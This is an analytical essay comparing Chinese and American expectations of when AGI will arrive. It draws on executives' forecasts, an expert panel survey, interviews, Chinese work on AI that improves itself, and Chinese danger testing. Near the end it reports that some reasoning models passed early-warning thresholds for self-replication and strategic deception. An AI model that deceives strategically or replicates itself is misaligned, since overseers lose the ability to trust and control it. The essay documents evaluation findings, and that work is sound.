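Without a current survey, the claim that Chinese researchers *now* expect AGI later rests on public statements, interviews and observers' impressions. For example, Chan (2026) writes in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies think AI is still a long way from rapidly improving itself. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reports that some engineers at leading Chinese labs see an existential threat as distant. These accounts may be right, but they cannot show how common such views are or how many years separate Chinese and American expectations.

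In *Trump on superintelligence*, however, jacquesthibs (2026) suspects that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, any gap between the countries might be small for AGI and large for superintelligence. The 2021 survey could not have detected this, because its respondents gave a single date for "strong AI", which covered both.

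## Public forecasts by leading researchers and company heads

The heads of the largest American AI companies have named years for AGI or something stronger, mostly between 2026 and 2030. Several of their Chinese counterparts have called AGI their goal without naming a year. This may explain much of the impression that Chinese researchers expect AGI later. But a mostly North American panel of experts expects AGI more than twenty years later than the American company heads with the earliest forecasts. No statement discussed here shows a gap that large between the two countries.

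### Forecasts with a date

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and experienced forecasters, collected dated statements by company heads to compare with its panel's answers. Fortune (2025) reports a later forecast that Sam Altman of OpenAI gave to the German newspaper *Die Welt*. Reuters' *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030* covers remarks by Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai). *What Chinese Scientists Think the World Could Look Like By 2049* summarizes in English a long-range report by a group of scientists.

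| Speaker and role | Date | Forecast | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI probably during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Sam Altman | September 2025 | By 2030, models that do things people cannot | Fortune |
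| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AI with all human cognitive abilities in perhaps 5–10 years, so 2030–2035 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | August 2025 | Agreed that AI and robots would replace all jobs by about 2030 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Zhang Peng, head of Zhipu | September 2025 | By 2030, AI above humans in one or several respects but far below in many | Reuters |
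| Chinese scientists' report | 2024 or 2025 | Early AGI prototypes in 2030, superintelligence in 2049 | *What Chinese Scientists Think the World Could Look Like By 2049* |

The forecasts differ in their targets almost as much as in their dates. Amodei's target, a system better than almost everyone, is harder to reach than most definitions of AGI, which a system could meet by matching a typical lawyer or programmer. Two months later Anthropic told the American government that it expected systems by 2027 to have the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Hassabis's definition requires every cognitive ability that people have, and his range of dates is the latest among the company heads. His forecast counts only partly as American here, because his laboratory has an American owner but is based in London.

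Reuters contrasted Zhang's remarks with Altman's prediction, a week earlier, that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. The two men may disagree less than this suggests. Fortune quotes Altman as saying he would be very surprised if no model could do things beyond human ability by 2030, and Zhang also expects AI to surpass people in some respects by then. A system that proved new theorems but could not run a restaurant would fulfil both predictions. Zhang's main objection was that superintelligence is too vague a concept to put a date on.

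Still, Zhang does seem to expect AGI later than Altman, who expected it before 2029. The AI Zhang described would fall far short of people in many areas, so it would not count as AGI on a strict definition. It is impossible to tell how much later he expects AGI, because he described AI in a particular year and did not say when it would reach a particular level.

### AGI as a goal without a year

ChinaTalk gathered statements by Chinese founders in early 2025. Liang Wenfeng called AGI the destination of his company, DeepSeek. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, spoke of planning for AGI on the basis of large models. Yan Junjie of MiniMax compared the road to AGI to the Long March, and Eddie Wu called AGI Alibaba's ultimate goal. None of these statements gives a year for AGI's arrival, though the same people may have given one elsewhere.

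Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, came closest to giving a forecast. He described AGI as the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. This is a plan of work, which he could hold while expecting AGI to take fifteen years, but hardly if he expected it to take fifty.

Robin Li, the head of Baidu, was much more doubtful. He said that the most powerful AI was far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to get there. So Chinese company heads disagree about how near AGI is, as American ones do.

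Some Chinese developers may simply dislike making forecasts. Lin Junyang of Alibaba recalls that in 2021 the company's chip designers asked him whether AI models would still use the Transformer, the design behind most language models, in three years, which is about how long a new chip takes to produce. He replied that he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. Three years later he was still there and models still used Transformers. He now regrets not having pushed the chip team harder.

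The number of dated forecasts from each country is a poor measure of what people there believe. Geopolitechs, whose author has taken part in many international discussions of AI, reports that Americans debate and model the arrival of AGI almost daily, while official Chinese statements say much less about it. It adds that Chinese companies often have no shared definition of AGI, so an executive who talks about it may be giving only a personal view. A founder who is under no pressure to name a year may stay silent whether he expects AGI early or late.

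### What the expert panel can stand for

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a much later date than the American company heads do. In a survey held between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the institute's panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

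The institute defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote sets a higher standard, top human performance, but neither version requires robots.

The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that it arrives this century, a condition that news reports can easily drop. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, their answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the even-odds year at about 2057. These figures are approximate, because multiplying the median answers to two questions does not give exactly the median answer to a single combined question.

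The panel includes people who work outside AI research or live outside the United States, so it is not a sample of American AI researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the institute invited highly cited computer scientists, researchers with top-rated papers at the main machine-learning conferences, economists, company staff and researchers at policy institutes. In the first survey, 67% of the experts lived in North America, or 62% after the team weighted the answers to match the people it had set out to reach. Since the team recruited partly through international conferences, some panellists may well have taken their first degree in China.

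Many of the experts do not work on AI itself. Across the first three surveys, 76 of the 339 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry, 68 were economists and 119 specialised in policy. The weighting gives these four groups about equal influence, so economists and policy specialists together account for about half of the result. The result is best read as the opinion of a mostly North American group of people whom policymakers might consult. The 2026 panel may have had a somewhat different make-up.

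Even so, the mix of professions may matter less than expected. The institute compared the four groups' answers to each question in pairs and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 20. This is hard to reconcile with Field and colleagues' finding that company researchers were more confident than academics about automated AI research. One possible reason is that only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked at the leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia).

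The panel's dates might also be too late. In the 2026 survey, the experts forecast the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that runs such tests, had already published a result of 3.1 hours. This is one measure in one year, and an expert could underestimate it and still be right about AGI, but it suggests caution about treating 2050 as a more sober forecast than the company heads' dates.

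The experts did not dismiss those dates either. In 2025 they gave an average 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cancer cures by itself. They gave 28% to a scenario in which AI remains a useful assistant and improves little.

### The Chinese scientists' report on 2049

*Tech Predictions and Future Visions 2049* gives the most explicit Chinese timetable. Yang Yuliang, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and former president of Fudan University, presented it at a scientists' forum in Tengchong, in south-west China. The English summary dates the forum to 6 December without a year, but it was probably held in 2024 or 2025, because the report covers about the next twenty-five years.

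Its authors expect early AGI prototypes to be working deep inside the main processes of industry by 2030. By 2035, they expect AI to be able to partly improve itself and employment to have changed substantially. In 2049, they expect AI to surpass the human brain and make discoveries that would have taken people decades. They think an AI can learn to improve itself only by acting in the physical world, where it can sense force and temperature and learn from its mistakes. If so, forecasts have to allow time for robots to develop as well as software.

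These dates look early compared with the expert panel's. The Chinese report places superintelligence in 2049, a year before the panel's median date for AGI. But an "early prototype" could be far less capable than the commercial system in the panel's question, and the report gives stages without probabilities, so it is unclear whether 2049 is a best guess or a hope.

The choice of 2049 may have a lot to do with the report's format. That year is the centenary of the People's Republic, and most of the report's ten technologies reach their final stage then. General-purpose robots become as common as smartphones, flying cars become widespread and commercial fusion power begins. Separate forecasts of superintelligence, flying cars and fusion would be unlikely to all produce the same year, so the writers probably chose 2049 first and then described what they thought could exist by then. Some of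 them might have forecast superintelligence by 2040 if the report had been about that year.

The report also draws on interviews with scientists from around the world and is not an official position. It is good evidence that a group of prominent Chinese scientists was willing to discuss AGI and superintelligence as ordinary prospects for the next few decades, but weak evidence about the year in which they expect either.

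### The AGI-Next summit

On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu held the AGI-Next summit in Beijing. The forecasts that leading Chinese developers made there were about competition between companies, although reports of the summit are a major source of the impression that these developers are pessimistic.

ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) is an abridged translation of talks by Tang Jie, Yang Zhilin and Lin Junyang and the panel discussion that followed. Tang warned that the success of China's open models, which anyone can download, might give a false picture because most American models are closed. He said the gap with the United States "might still be widening". Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), another English version of the panel, quotes him more mildly in its introduction, as saying that the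 gap may not have narrowed.

The moderator, Li Guangmi, then asked the panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years (2029 to 2031).

Yao Shunyu, who had recently moved from OpenAI to Tencent, thought the probability quite high but gave no number. He said Chinese teams can reproduce a new method within months once someone has shown it works, and often improve on it, as they did with electric vehicles. To lead, they would need to make advanced chips, which depends above all on lithography machines (the equipment that prints circuits onto silicon). They would also need business customers who are more willing to pay, and more researchers prepared to work on ideas that might fail. He chose OpenAI when asked which company would lead if a new approach to AI emerged by 2027.

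Lin called it a dangerous question, since speakers at such events are not supposed to be pessimistic. He said American companies had far more computing power and spent much of it on research into the next generation of models, while his own side used most of its computing power to serve existing customers. He saw some hope in this scarcity because it forces engineers to design chips, software and models to work well together. When Li pressed him for a number, he said 20% and called that already very optimistic.

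Yang Qiang, a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, compared AI with the internet, which began in the United States before Chinese companies caught up and built world-leading applications such as WeChat. He expected China to do well in consumer products first and in business software later. Tang acknowledged a gap in research but thought that younger Chinese researchers were more willing to take risks, and that the government could help by giving them more time for real innovation. Neither gave a probability.

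News coverage made these answers sound more definite. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* puts Lin's estimate at less than 20%, but he says 20% in both transcripts. The article also reports that Yao gave three to five years as a realistic time for China to catch up, but that period came from the moderator's question.

All of these forecasts are about catching up. Lin's 20% is an estimate of who will be ahead around 2030, and he could have given it whether he expected AGI in 2028 or in 2060.

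Doubt that Chinese companies will catch up fits well with expecting AGI early. Someone who expects American companies to reach AGI in two years, and to use it to speed up their own research, has good reason to think Chinese companies will not overtake them in five. Yao's optimism rests on how quickly Chinese teams copy proven methods, an advantage that matters most when new methods appear slowly. This doesn't show what Lin or Yao expects, but reading Lin's answer as a late forecast for AGI could get his view backwards.

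The speakers' predictions about the technology itself were not especially cautious. Tang believed that a fundamentally new approach would arrive in 2026. In Geopolitechs' translation, Lin says that tasks confined to screens may be solved in 2026 and that the next three to five years will be about AI that acts in the physical world. In ChinaTalk's translation, he says only that some of this could happen quite quickly. The difference matters a lot because solving every task on a screen would come close to many definitions of AGI. Zhang Bo, the Tsinghua professor who closed the summit, gave no dates. He thought that building machines able to bear responsibility for their actions was still a difficult technical problem.

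### Country or role

American company heads sound more confident than Chinese ones. Amodei, Altman and Musk all named years no later than 2030, while Zhang Peng expected AI to still be far below people in many areas then. But Zhang's is the only dated Chinese forecast in this comparison, and he gave it while objecting to the question.

The gap between company heads and researchers is easier to measure. The latest year Amodei gives is 2027, which is 23 years before the panel's conditional median and about 30 years before the even-odds date implied by the panel's answers. For Chinese and American company heads to differ that much, the typical Chinese company head would have to expect AGI around 2050 or later. Robin Li might expect that, but it is hard to believe that Yang Zhilin does, or Liang Wenfeng, who has made AGI the purpose of his company.

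Professors in the two countries seem to agree more with each other than with the company heads. Song-Chun Zhu in Beijing thinks that companies are going in the wrong direction and that most of their executives have done no deep research on AGI. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who teaches at New York University, has long argued that training on text alone cannot produce human-level intelligence. Neither man's criticism of the companies' approach includes a date for AGI.

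*Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024) translates a 2024 Beijing panel at which Chinese specialists had the same argument. Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, said that people who expected current methods to hit their limits soon were not real practitioners. Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, who had discussed the question with LeCun, agreed that large models were an important way to AGI but suspected that some parts of human intelligence would remain out of their reach. Researchers appear to disagree about the technical route within each country at least as much as between the two countries.

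Professors and company heads also differ in what they know and in what they stand to gain, so incentives alone don't explain how role affects forecasts. An executive at Anthropic sees unreleased models months before a professor does, and so may have better grounds for an early date as well as more reason to announce one.

### Motives, selection and changes of mind

Predicting that AGI will arrive soon can help a company raise money, as Zhu has complained, but the incentive was probably stronger in the United States. In early 2025, according to ChinaTalk, OpenAI was worth $300 billion and Anthropic $61.5 billion, while none of the main Chinese start-ups was worth more than $3.3 billion, excluding DeepSeek, which had no outside investors. Liang said that Chinese investors wanted quick returns. Allen Zhu Xiaohu, a prominent Chinese venture capitalist, had dismissed believers in AGI as delusional.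 A founder who told him that AGI was three years away might have lost his investment, even though the same claim could have helped them raise money in San Francisco. Founders with the same beliefs could therefore have good reasons to make different public forecasts.

Zhipu and MiniMax had raised over $1 billion between them on the Hong Kong stock exchange in the week of the AGI-Next summit. Tang therefore had an obvious reason to sound confident, which makes his warning more credible. But Chinese developers also want more chips and more state support, and describing how far behind they are is one way to ask for both. Li Guangmi ended the panel with an appeal for more computing power for young researchers.

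Another problem is how the statements were selected. The Forecasting Research Institute chose its American examples to contrast with its panel, and presents them as aggressive predictions. ChinaTalk arranged its Chinese quotations as a staged debate over whether China was racing towards AGI. Both choices are reasonable, but neither produces a representative list. Journalists in both countries are also more likely to quote someone who says something striking about 2027 than an executive who thinks AGI will probably take fifteen or twenty years.

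Being good at AI research does not make someone good at forecasting either. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that a researcher can publish papers on one kind of algorithm without being able to judge trends across the whole field. The Forecasting Research Institute's results offer a partial check, because its panel also includes "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting political events. The superforecasters' median year for AGI, on the same condition, was 2047, so the panel's late dates are not just the result of asking specialists who have never learned to forecast.

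Forecasters also change their minds, sometimes more than once. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) tracks individuals because a group's average can change just because different people answered. Three researchers associated with AI Futures, a group known for its early dates, moved their forecasts to later dates during 2025. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, then moved theirs to earlier dates in 2026. In China, Allen Zhu called AGI a delusion, then said about a year later, in February 2025, that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it.

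Most of the American statements in the table date from 2025, as does Zhang Peng's. Comparing what Amodei said in January 2025 with what the Chinese speakers said at the summit a year later would mix a difference between countries with the effect of a year of progress in AI.

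## Interviews and writings on AI that improves itself

Many American forecasts of early AGI depend on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, and the better AI repeats the process. Observers often report that researchers in China doubt this will happen soon, or expect AGI to come through robots instead. Interviews provide little evidence of that scepticism, and by September 2026 one of China's leading AI companies was putting a large part of its new funding into self-improvement.

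### From automated research to early dates

At the leading American companies, recursive self-improvement has become the main theory of how to build AGI, according to Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. The argument has four steps:

1. AI becomes good enough at programming to do most of what software engineers do.
2. Much of AI research is programming, so the same systems begin to build models and run experiments, and later to decide which experiments are worth running.
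3. Human working time no longer limits the pace of research, so progress speeds up.
4. Each new model is better at research than the last, so progress keeps speeding up until AI can do the remaining things that people can do.

Very fast progress of this kind is called an intelligence explosion. Qian reports that in January 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI might do most or all of a software engineer's current work within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI is aiming for AI that builds its own successor in 2028. Someone who accepts those dates and the rest of the argument will find it hard to expect AGI much later than the early 2030s.

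People who agree on how much is left to discover can still make very different forecasts if they disagree about automation. Suppose reaching AGI would take another 24 years of research at the pace of early 2026, divided into six blocks of four years' work.

| Belief about automation | Years for each block | AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| AI never speeds up research | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2050 |
| Each block doubles the speed of all research | 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.13 | 2034 |
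| Each block doubles the speed, but only for half of the work | 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25, 2.13, 2.06 | 2042 |

A forecaster who expects the full speed-up predicts AGI 16 years earlier than one who is equally optimistic about the science but expects no speed-up.

### The steps that sceptics deny

Someone can doubt that AI will take over AI research and still expect it to write most of the code. Fifteen of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished carrying out research from coming up with ideas for it, and many expected the ideas to be harder for AI. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical in their data. Two participants thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. On either view, AI would make engineers much faster without replacing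 the people who decide what to try.

Other sceptics accept that AI can do research but doubt that progress will keep accelerating. Participants mentioned limits on computing power in 11 interviews and limits on data in five, though some thought engineers could overcome the computing limits. If half of the work is waiting for models to train, faster researchers speed up only the other half, as in the last row of the table. Discoveries may also get harder. If each block holds twice as much work as the one before, doubling the speed with each block only keeps the pace steady.

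Zhang Peng of Zhipu describes something similar in Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*. He says people first saw algorithms as the main obstacle to progress, then data, then computing power, and now some are worried about algorithms again. If obstacles keep shifting like this, AI that quickly invents better algorithms would soon be limited by something else. Zhang still thinks AGI, sensibly defined, is probably achievable, and that the main question is how long it will take.

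Peter Bentley, a professor at University College London, objects more strongly in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*. He calls it nonsense that AI will start producing better and better AI by itself, because AI would also have to improve its own hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. Many Chinese scientists also stress the physical world, so this emphasis is not unique to China.

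### Who took part in the interviews

The best-known evidence of Chinese scepticism about an intelligence explosion comes from interviews that Field and colleagues held in August and September 2025.

Seven of the 25 participants had written relevant papers, and eight came from workshops at two large machine-learning conferences. The other ten came through recommendations and through contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers. Seven participants worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profit organisations. The study counted five companies as leading, none of them Chinese. The team also sought out dissenters, so the results cannot show how common a view is in any country.

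The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research, whether participants expected an intelligence explosion, and which milestones would show that one was near. They also asked about risks, secrecy and regulation. In the 14 core questions, they did not ask participants to name a year or compare countries.

Field and colleagues report widespread scepticism in China but warn that this finding is based on limited data. They do not say how many participants had contact with Chinese research communities, and they quote only one such participant, a professor at a university in China.

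The professor said that people who respond to posts about an intelligence explosion on Weibo, a Chinese social network, do not think it is possible, and then added that "they think it's years ahead". These are different beliefs, and someone could hold the second and still expect an intelligence explosion in 2032. Weibo is open to everyone, so the people responding may not have been researchers. The professor also observed that Chinese AI companies care about applications and making money, but this is more about what the companies want than what their scientists expect.

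The professor, the only identified participant from a Chinese university, reports that others in China do not take automated research seriously, but does not seem to share their scepticism. Elsewhere in the study, the professor predicts that humans will become the bottleneck in AI research and that companies will try by all means to remove them. The professor also gives a concrete milestone, a model that can write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake.

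European participants described similar scepticism in Germany and Britain, and one contrasted it with the "completely different mindset" of Silicon Valley. Some American academics were doubtful too. One participant said that anyone who raised the subject in academic circles risked seeming like a crackpot. If these impressions are right, the staff of a few companies, mostly in California, are unusual in not sharing this scepticism.

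### The embodied route to AGI

Many Chinese scientists describe a different route to AGI, through embodied AI, which senses and acts in the physical world. Zhang Peng, whom Qian quotes, says developers first build a "brain" that handles language and images and can judge what is happening in the physical world. It includes a world model, which predicts how the world will respond to an action, such as where a cup will land if someone knocks it off a table. Developers then give the brain hands and feet, and the system learns from whether its actions succeed or fail and tries again.

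Part of the case for giving AI a body is that it could then collect new data. Eddie Wu of Alibaba argues that existing data, however vast, contain only what people have already expressed. An AI that acts in the world gets new information from every attempt, and Wu thinks that after enough attempts it could go beyond what it learned in training.

Prominent scientists support parts of this route, but they differ on where the body fits in. The table follows Qian's account.

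| Scientist | Position | Role of physical interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Bo | Tsinghua University | The last of three stages, after conversation with people and action in virtual worlds |
| Zhou Bowen | Head of Shanghai AI Lab | The final stage of AGI development |
| Andrew Yao | Turing Award winner | Crucial for understanding the physical world, but large models remain the foundation |
| Wang Zhongyuan | Head of the Beijing Academy of AI | Interaction with people in the real world is the key ability for AGI |
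| Song-Chun Zhu | Head of the Beijing Institute for General AI | His institute wants AI to form its own values by learning among people |
| Ya-Qin Zhang | Tsinghua University | A stage on the way to AI that also has a biological side |

CSET names Ya-Qin Zhang, Tan Tieniu, Wang Yequan and Sun Aixin among the scientists who think embodied AI is the approach most likely to produce an early form of AGI.

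Others put less weight on robots. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named three routes to AGI: mathematics and programming, models that take in several kinds of input, and natural language. Qian finds no clear interest in robots at DeepSeek. Yan Junjie of MiniMax holds that AGI must handle several kinds of input, which does not require a body. Even Zhipu treats programming agents (AI systems that program with little supervision) as central, despite Zhang Peng's account of hands and feet. CSET adds that China is backing brain-inspired AI and systems that connect computers to human brains. In the United States, Google DeepMind and the start-up World Labs are also building world models.

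### Whether a body makes the loop slower

Qian concludes that the Chinese version of self-improvement would take far longer than the months many American executives talk about. A computer can often test a change to a program in seconds, but each attempt by a robot learning to fold shirts takes as long as the folding does. Robots also have to be built, and they wear out.

But much of this delay disappears if robots share what they learn. If a skill takes ten million attempts of 30 seconds each, one robot working day and night would need nine and a half years to learn it, while a thousand robots pooling their experience would need about three and a half days. CSET lists sharing between agents as one of the attractions of the embodied approach, and Qian reports that Chinese local governments have paid for training centres where hundreds of robots practise real tasks.

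World models could save more time by letting a system rehearse an action before trying it. A physical body may not be essential, since Zhu's own AGI agent, Tongtong, exists only in simulation.

Some delays would remain, because a factory has to make a new robotic hand before anyone can test it, and a thousand copies would not help much in finding out how a joint behaves after five years of use. These delays matter less if AI needs a body only at the last stage, as Zhang Bo and Zhou think. In that case, AI could automate most of its own research before robots become the limit, and then help design the robots.

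The embodied route is therefore a possible reason to expect later dates, but it is not evidence that its supporters do. Qian gives no forecasts by the scientists in the table. The Chinese scientists' report on 2049 gives physical action a similar role but still forecasts partial self-improvement by 2035.

If supporters of the route do not count a system as AGI until it has a body, they could also give later dates than other researchers while agreeing with them about software.

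### Chinese work on self-improving software

Chinese laboratories are also pursuing the software route. Qian reports that MiniMax, which many of its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, claimed in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of the new code added to its shared codebase. This claim concerns the first step of the American argument. AI could write that much of the code while people still chose every experiment.

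CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes a later article in which MiniMax's researchers went further. They wrote that MiniMax 2.7 could update its memory and build complex skills while running training experiments, and that this experience fed back into its learning.

The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, published a similar project in September 2025. According to Qian, its system records how AI agents use tools and feeds the records straight back into training. The institute says the system also discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The number would matter more if the designs made later models better at finding further designs, as the argument for an intelligence explosion requires.

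Qian notes that neither MiniMax nor the institute presented this work as recursive self-improvement. The institute linked it to the government's policy of spreading AI through the economy. Anyone who judged Chinese expectations by how often laboratories use the American term would have missed both projects. But the work does not show that the laboratories expect AGI soon, because, as Qian points out, automatic programming is useful whatever a company believes about AGI.

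In September 2026, Chinese researchers directly addressed AI that improves itself in the paper *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The paper has 35 authors, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). CNA reported that they came from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, among others.

The paper sets out five stages. At first, AI only carries out improvements that engineers have designed. It then chooses how to upgrade itself, and later decides what new information or experience it needs and adapts after its release. In the final stage, it keeps improving the methods it uses to improve itself. The improvements have to last and pass to later systems, so a chatbot that corrects one of its answers does not qualify.

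The paper describes a fairly clear path in software engineering and greater difficulties in robotics and scientific discovery. This conflicts with the idea that Chinese researchers expect self-improvement to come mainly through robots, especially as some of the paper's authors work at the laboratory that Zhou heads. The paper gives no timetable. According to Live Science, it also warns that the approach would be pointless if developing and testing each new model cost more than the improvement was worth.

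### What Zhipu and Tencent scientists said in 2026

Tang Jie of Zhipu has given the most detailed Chinese account of self-improvement in practice. In a letter to staff earlier in 2026, he put AGI ahead of short-term commercial gains, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"*. He named four priorities for the next two years, including "fully self-training" AI and strict safety controls. The Hong Kong financial news service 經濟通 explains in *智譜創始人唐傑︰未來兩年戰略性投入四大核心引擎* that self-training means AI systems creating new knowledge by competing with each other. Zhipu would also let a system rewrite its own code inside a secure test environment.

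In the letter, Tang set a very high bar for AGI, requiring that it be able to produce original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. He called the trend from AGI to superintelligence irreversible. The two-year period is the length of his investment plan, not a forecast of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive.

On 17 September, Tang published a long post on X and shared a technical article by Zhipu, as 澎湃新闻's *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026) reports. Zhipu had spent two weeks getting its GLM-5.3-Flash model to run on Chinese-made chips and had roughly tripled how much the system could process. An agent based on GLM-5.3 did most of this work, according to 吕's *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* (2026).

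Tang wrote that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement but that "the smallest loop" already existed, because the model was improving the system that ran it. According to a fuller report of the post, 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026), he added that people still set the goals, built the tests and reviewed every risky change. Running a model faster makes it cheaper to use and frees chips for research, but it does not make the model more intelligent. The result is therefore weak evidence that improvements will build on each other, though it is good evidence that AI can do demanding engineering.

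The agent got stuck more often on working out why a change had made things worse than on writing the code, which seldom stopped it. A full test took hours, so Tang's team had to build quick checks that showed where the fault was. Slow feedback is evidently a problem for software as well as robots, and in this case people solved it.

CNA reports that Zhipu will also put about 60% of the net proceeds from a $5 billion fundraising round, or roughly $3 billion, into its next models and its self-training system. Some of that money will pay for ordinary model development. Zhipu plans for each generation of models to help produce the training data, practice tasks and computing infrastructure for the next.

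Two reports from November 2026 seem to show Chinese scientists becoming more interested in self-improvement, but much of their material is older. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang called self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warned of new risks for human oversight. jacquesthibs cites Zhipu's aim of a "fully self-training" model, an aim already stated in Tang's letter and the company's September funding announcement. Calling self-improvement a critical path does not show when Tang expects AGI. If he thinks AGI depends on self-improvement and that Zhipu is still far from achieving it, he may expect AGI later than someone who thinks AGI is possible without it.

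jacquesthibs also quotes Tencent's chief AI scientist as calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Yao Shunyu holds that post, according to NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China's AGI Push*. The phrase could mean that the idea is obvious or that there is less to it than people claim, so it is poor evidence for either view.

Yao's remarks at the AGI-Next summit in January are more informative. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said that researchers in China tend to avoid risky problems, such as long-term memory and continual learning, where people do not know how to find a solution or whether one exists. An AI that keeps improving after its release would probably need both long-term memory and continual learning. Yao doubted that many people in China would take on such problems, which is different from doubting that anyone will solve them.

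## When Chinese researchers expect serious dangers

Chinese scientists have warned of severe dangers from AI for years but have rarely said when they expect those dangers. They treat fraud and manipulation as present problems, and Chinese officials say the same of cyberattacks. Warnings about loss of control usually concern a level of AI that does not exist yet. No Chinese scientist or official discussed here gives a year or a probability for a catastrophe.

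### Deepfakes and cyberattack

Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University called the faults of machine learning "an immediate worry rather than a long-term concern". He meant biased algorithms and deepfakes (faked images or recordings of real people), according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three senior scientists. In 2022 he already considered deepfake fraud a significant risk but dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to make weapons.

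The clearest Chinese statement that AI has already made cyberattacks more dangerous comes from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, he warned on 13 September 2026 that advanced American models could endanger the computer systems that China's essential services depend on. He named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, both of which existed when he wrote.

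Chinese models are now close behind American ones. In *Closing in on Mythos 5* (November 2026), Colville reported that a model from Moonshot, a Beijing company, scored only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark, even though Moonshot had removed dangerous cyber-related data. A benchmark is much simpler than a real network, and defenders can use the same skills as attackers. Still, the result gave people in Beijing reason to doubt that dangerous cyber capabilities were a decade away.

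### What Chinese testers found

Shanghai AI Laboratory, the state-backed institute that Zhou Bowen heads, has tested models for dangerous capabilities using a framework it had written with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. It published the results in July 2025 in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. For each danger, the framework has a yellow line as an early warning and a red line past which developers should stop.

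| Danger | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models past the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Testers could not rule out that most models were past the yellow line |
| Self-replication, strategic deception | Most models below the yellow line, some reasoning models past it |
| Cyberattack, uncontrolled AI research | No model past the yellow line |

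No model crossed a red line. The testers therefore saw manipulation as a present concern, biological weapons as a possible one and cyberattacks as a more distant one. They did not estimate when models would cross the remaining lines.

Two months earlier, the American company Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about biological weapons. It added stricter safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help someone with basic technical training make such weapons. The two findings are not equivalent, because Anthropic's threshold is set at a more serious danger than an early-warning line is. But neither team could show that its models were safe in this respect, and the comparison does not suggest that the Chinese testers thought the danger was years further away.

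The cyberattack results are out of date. Fourteen months after the laboratory found that no model had crossed the yellow line, Chen was warning about American models already in use. A Chinese expert's mid-2025 view of cyber risk is therefore an unreliable indication of that expert's view in late 2026.

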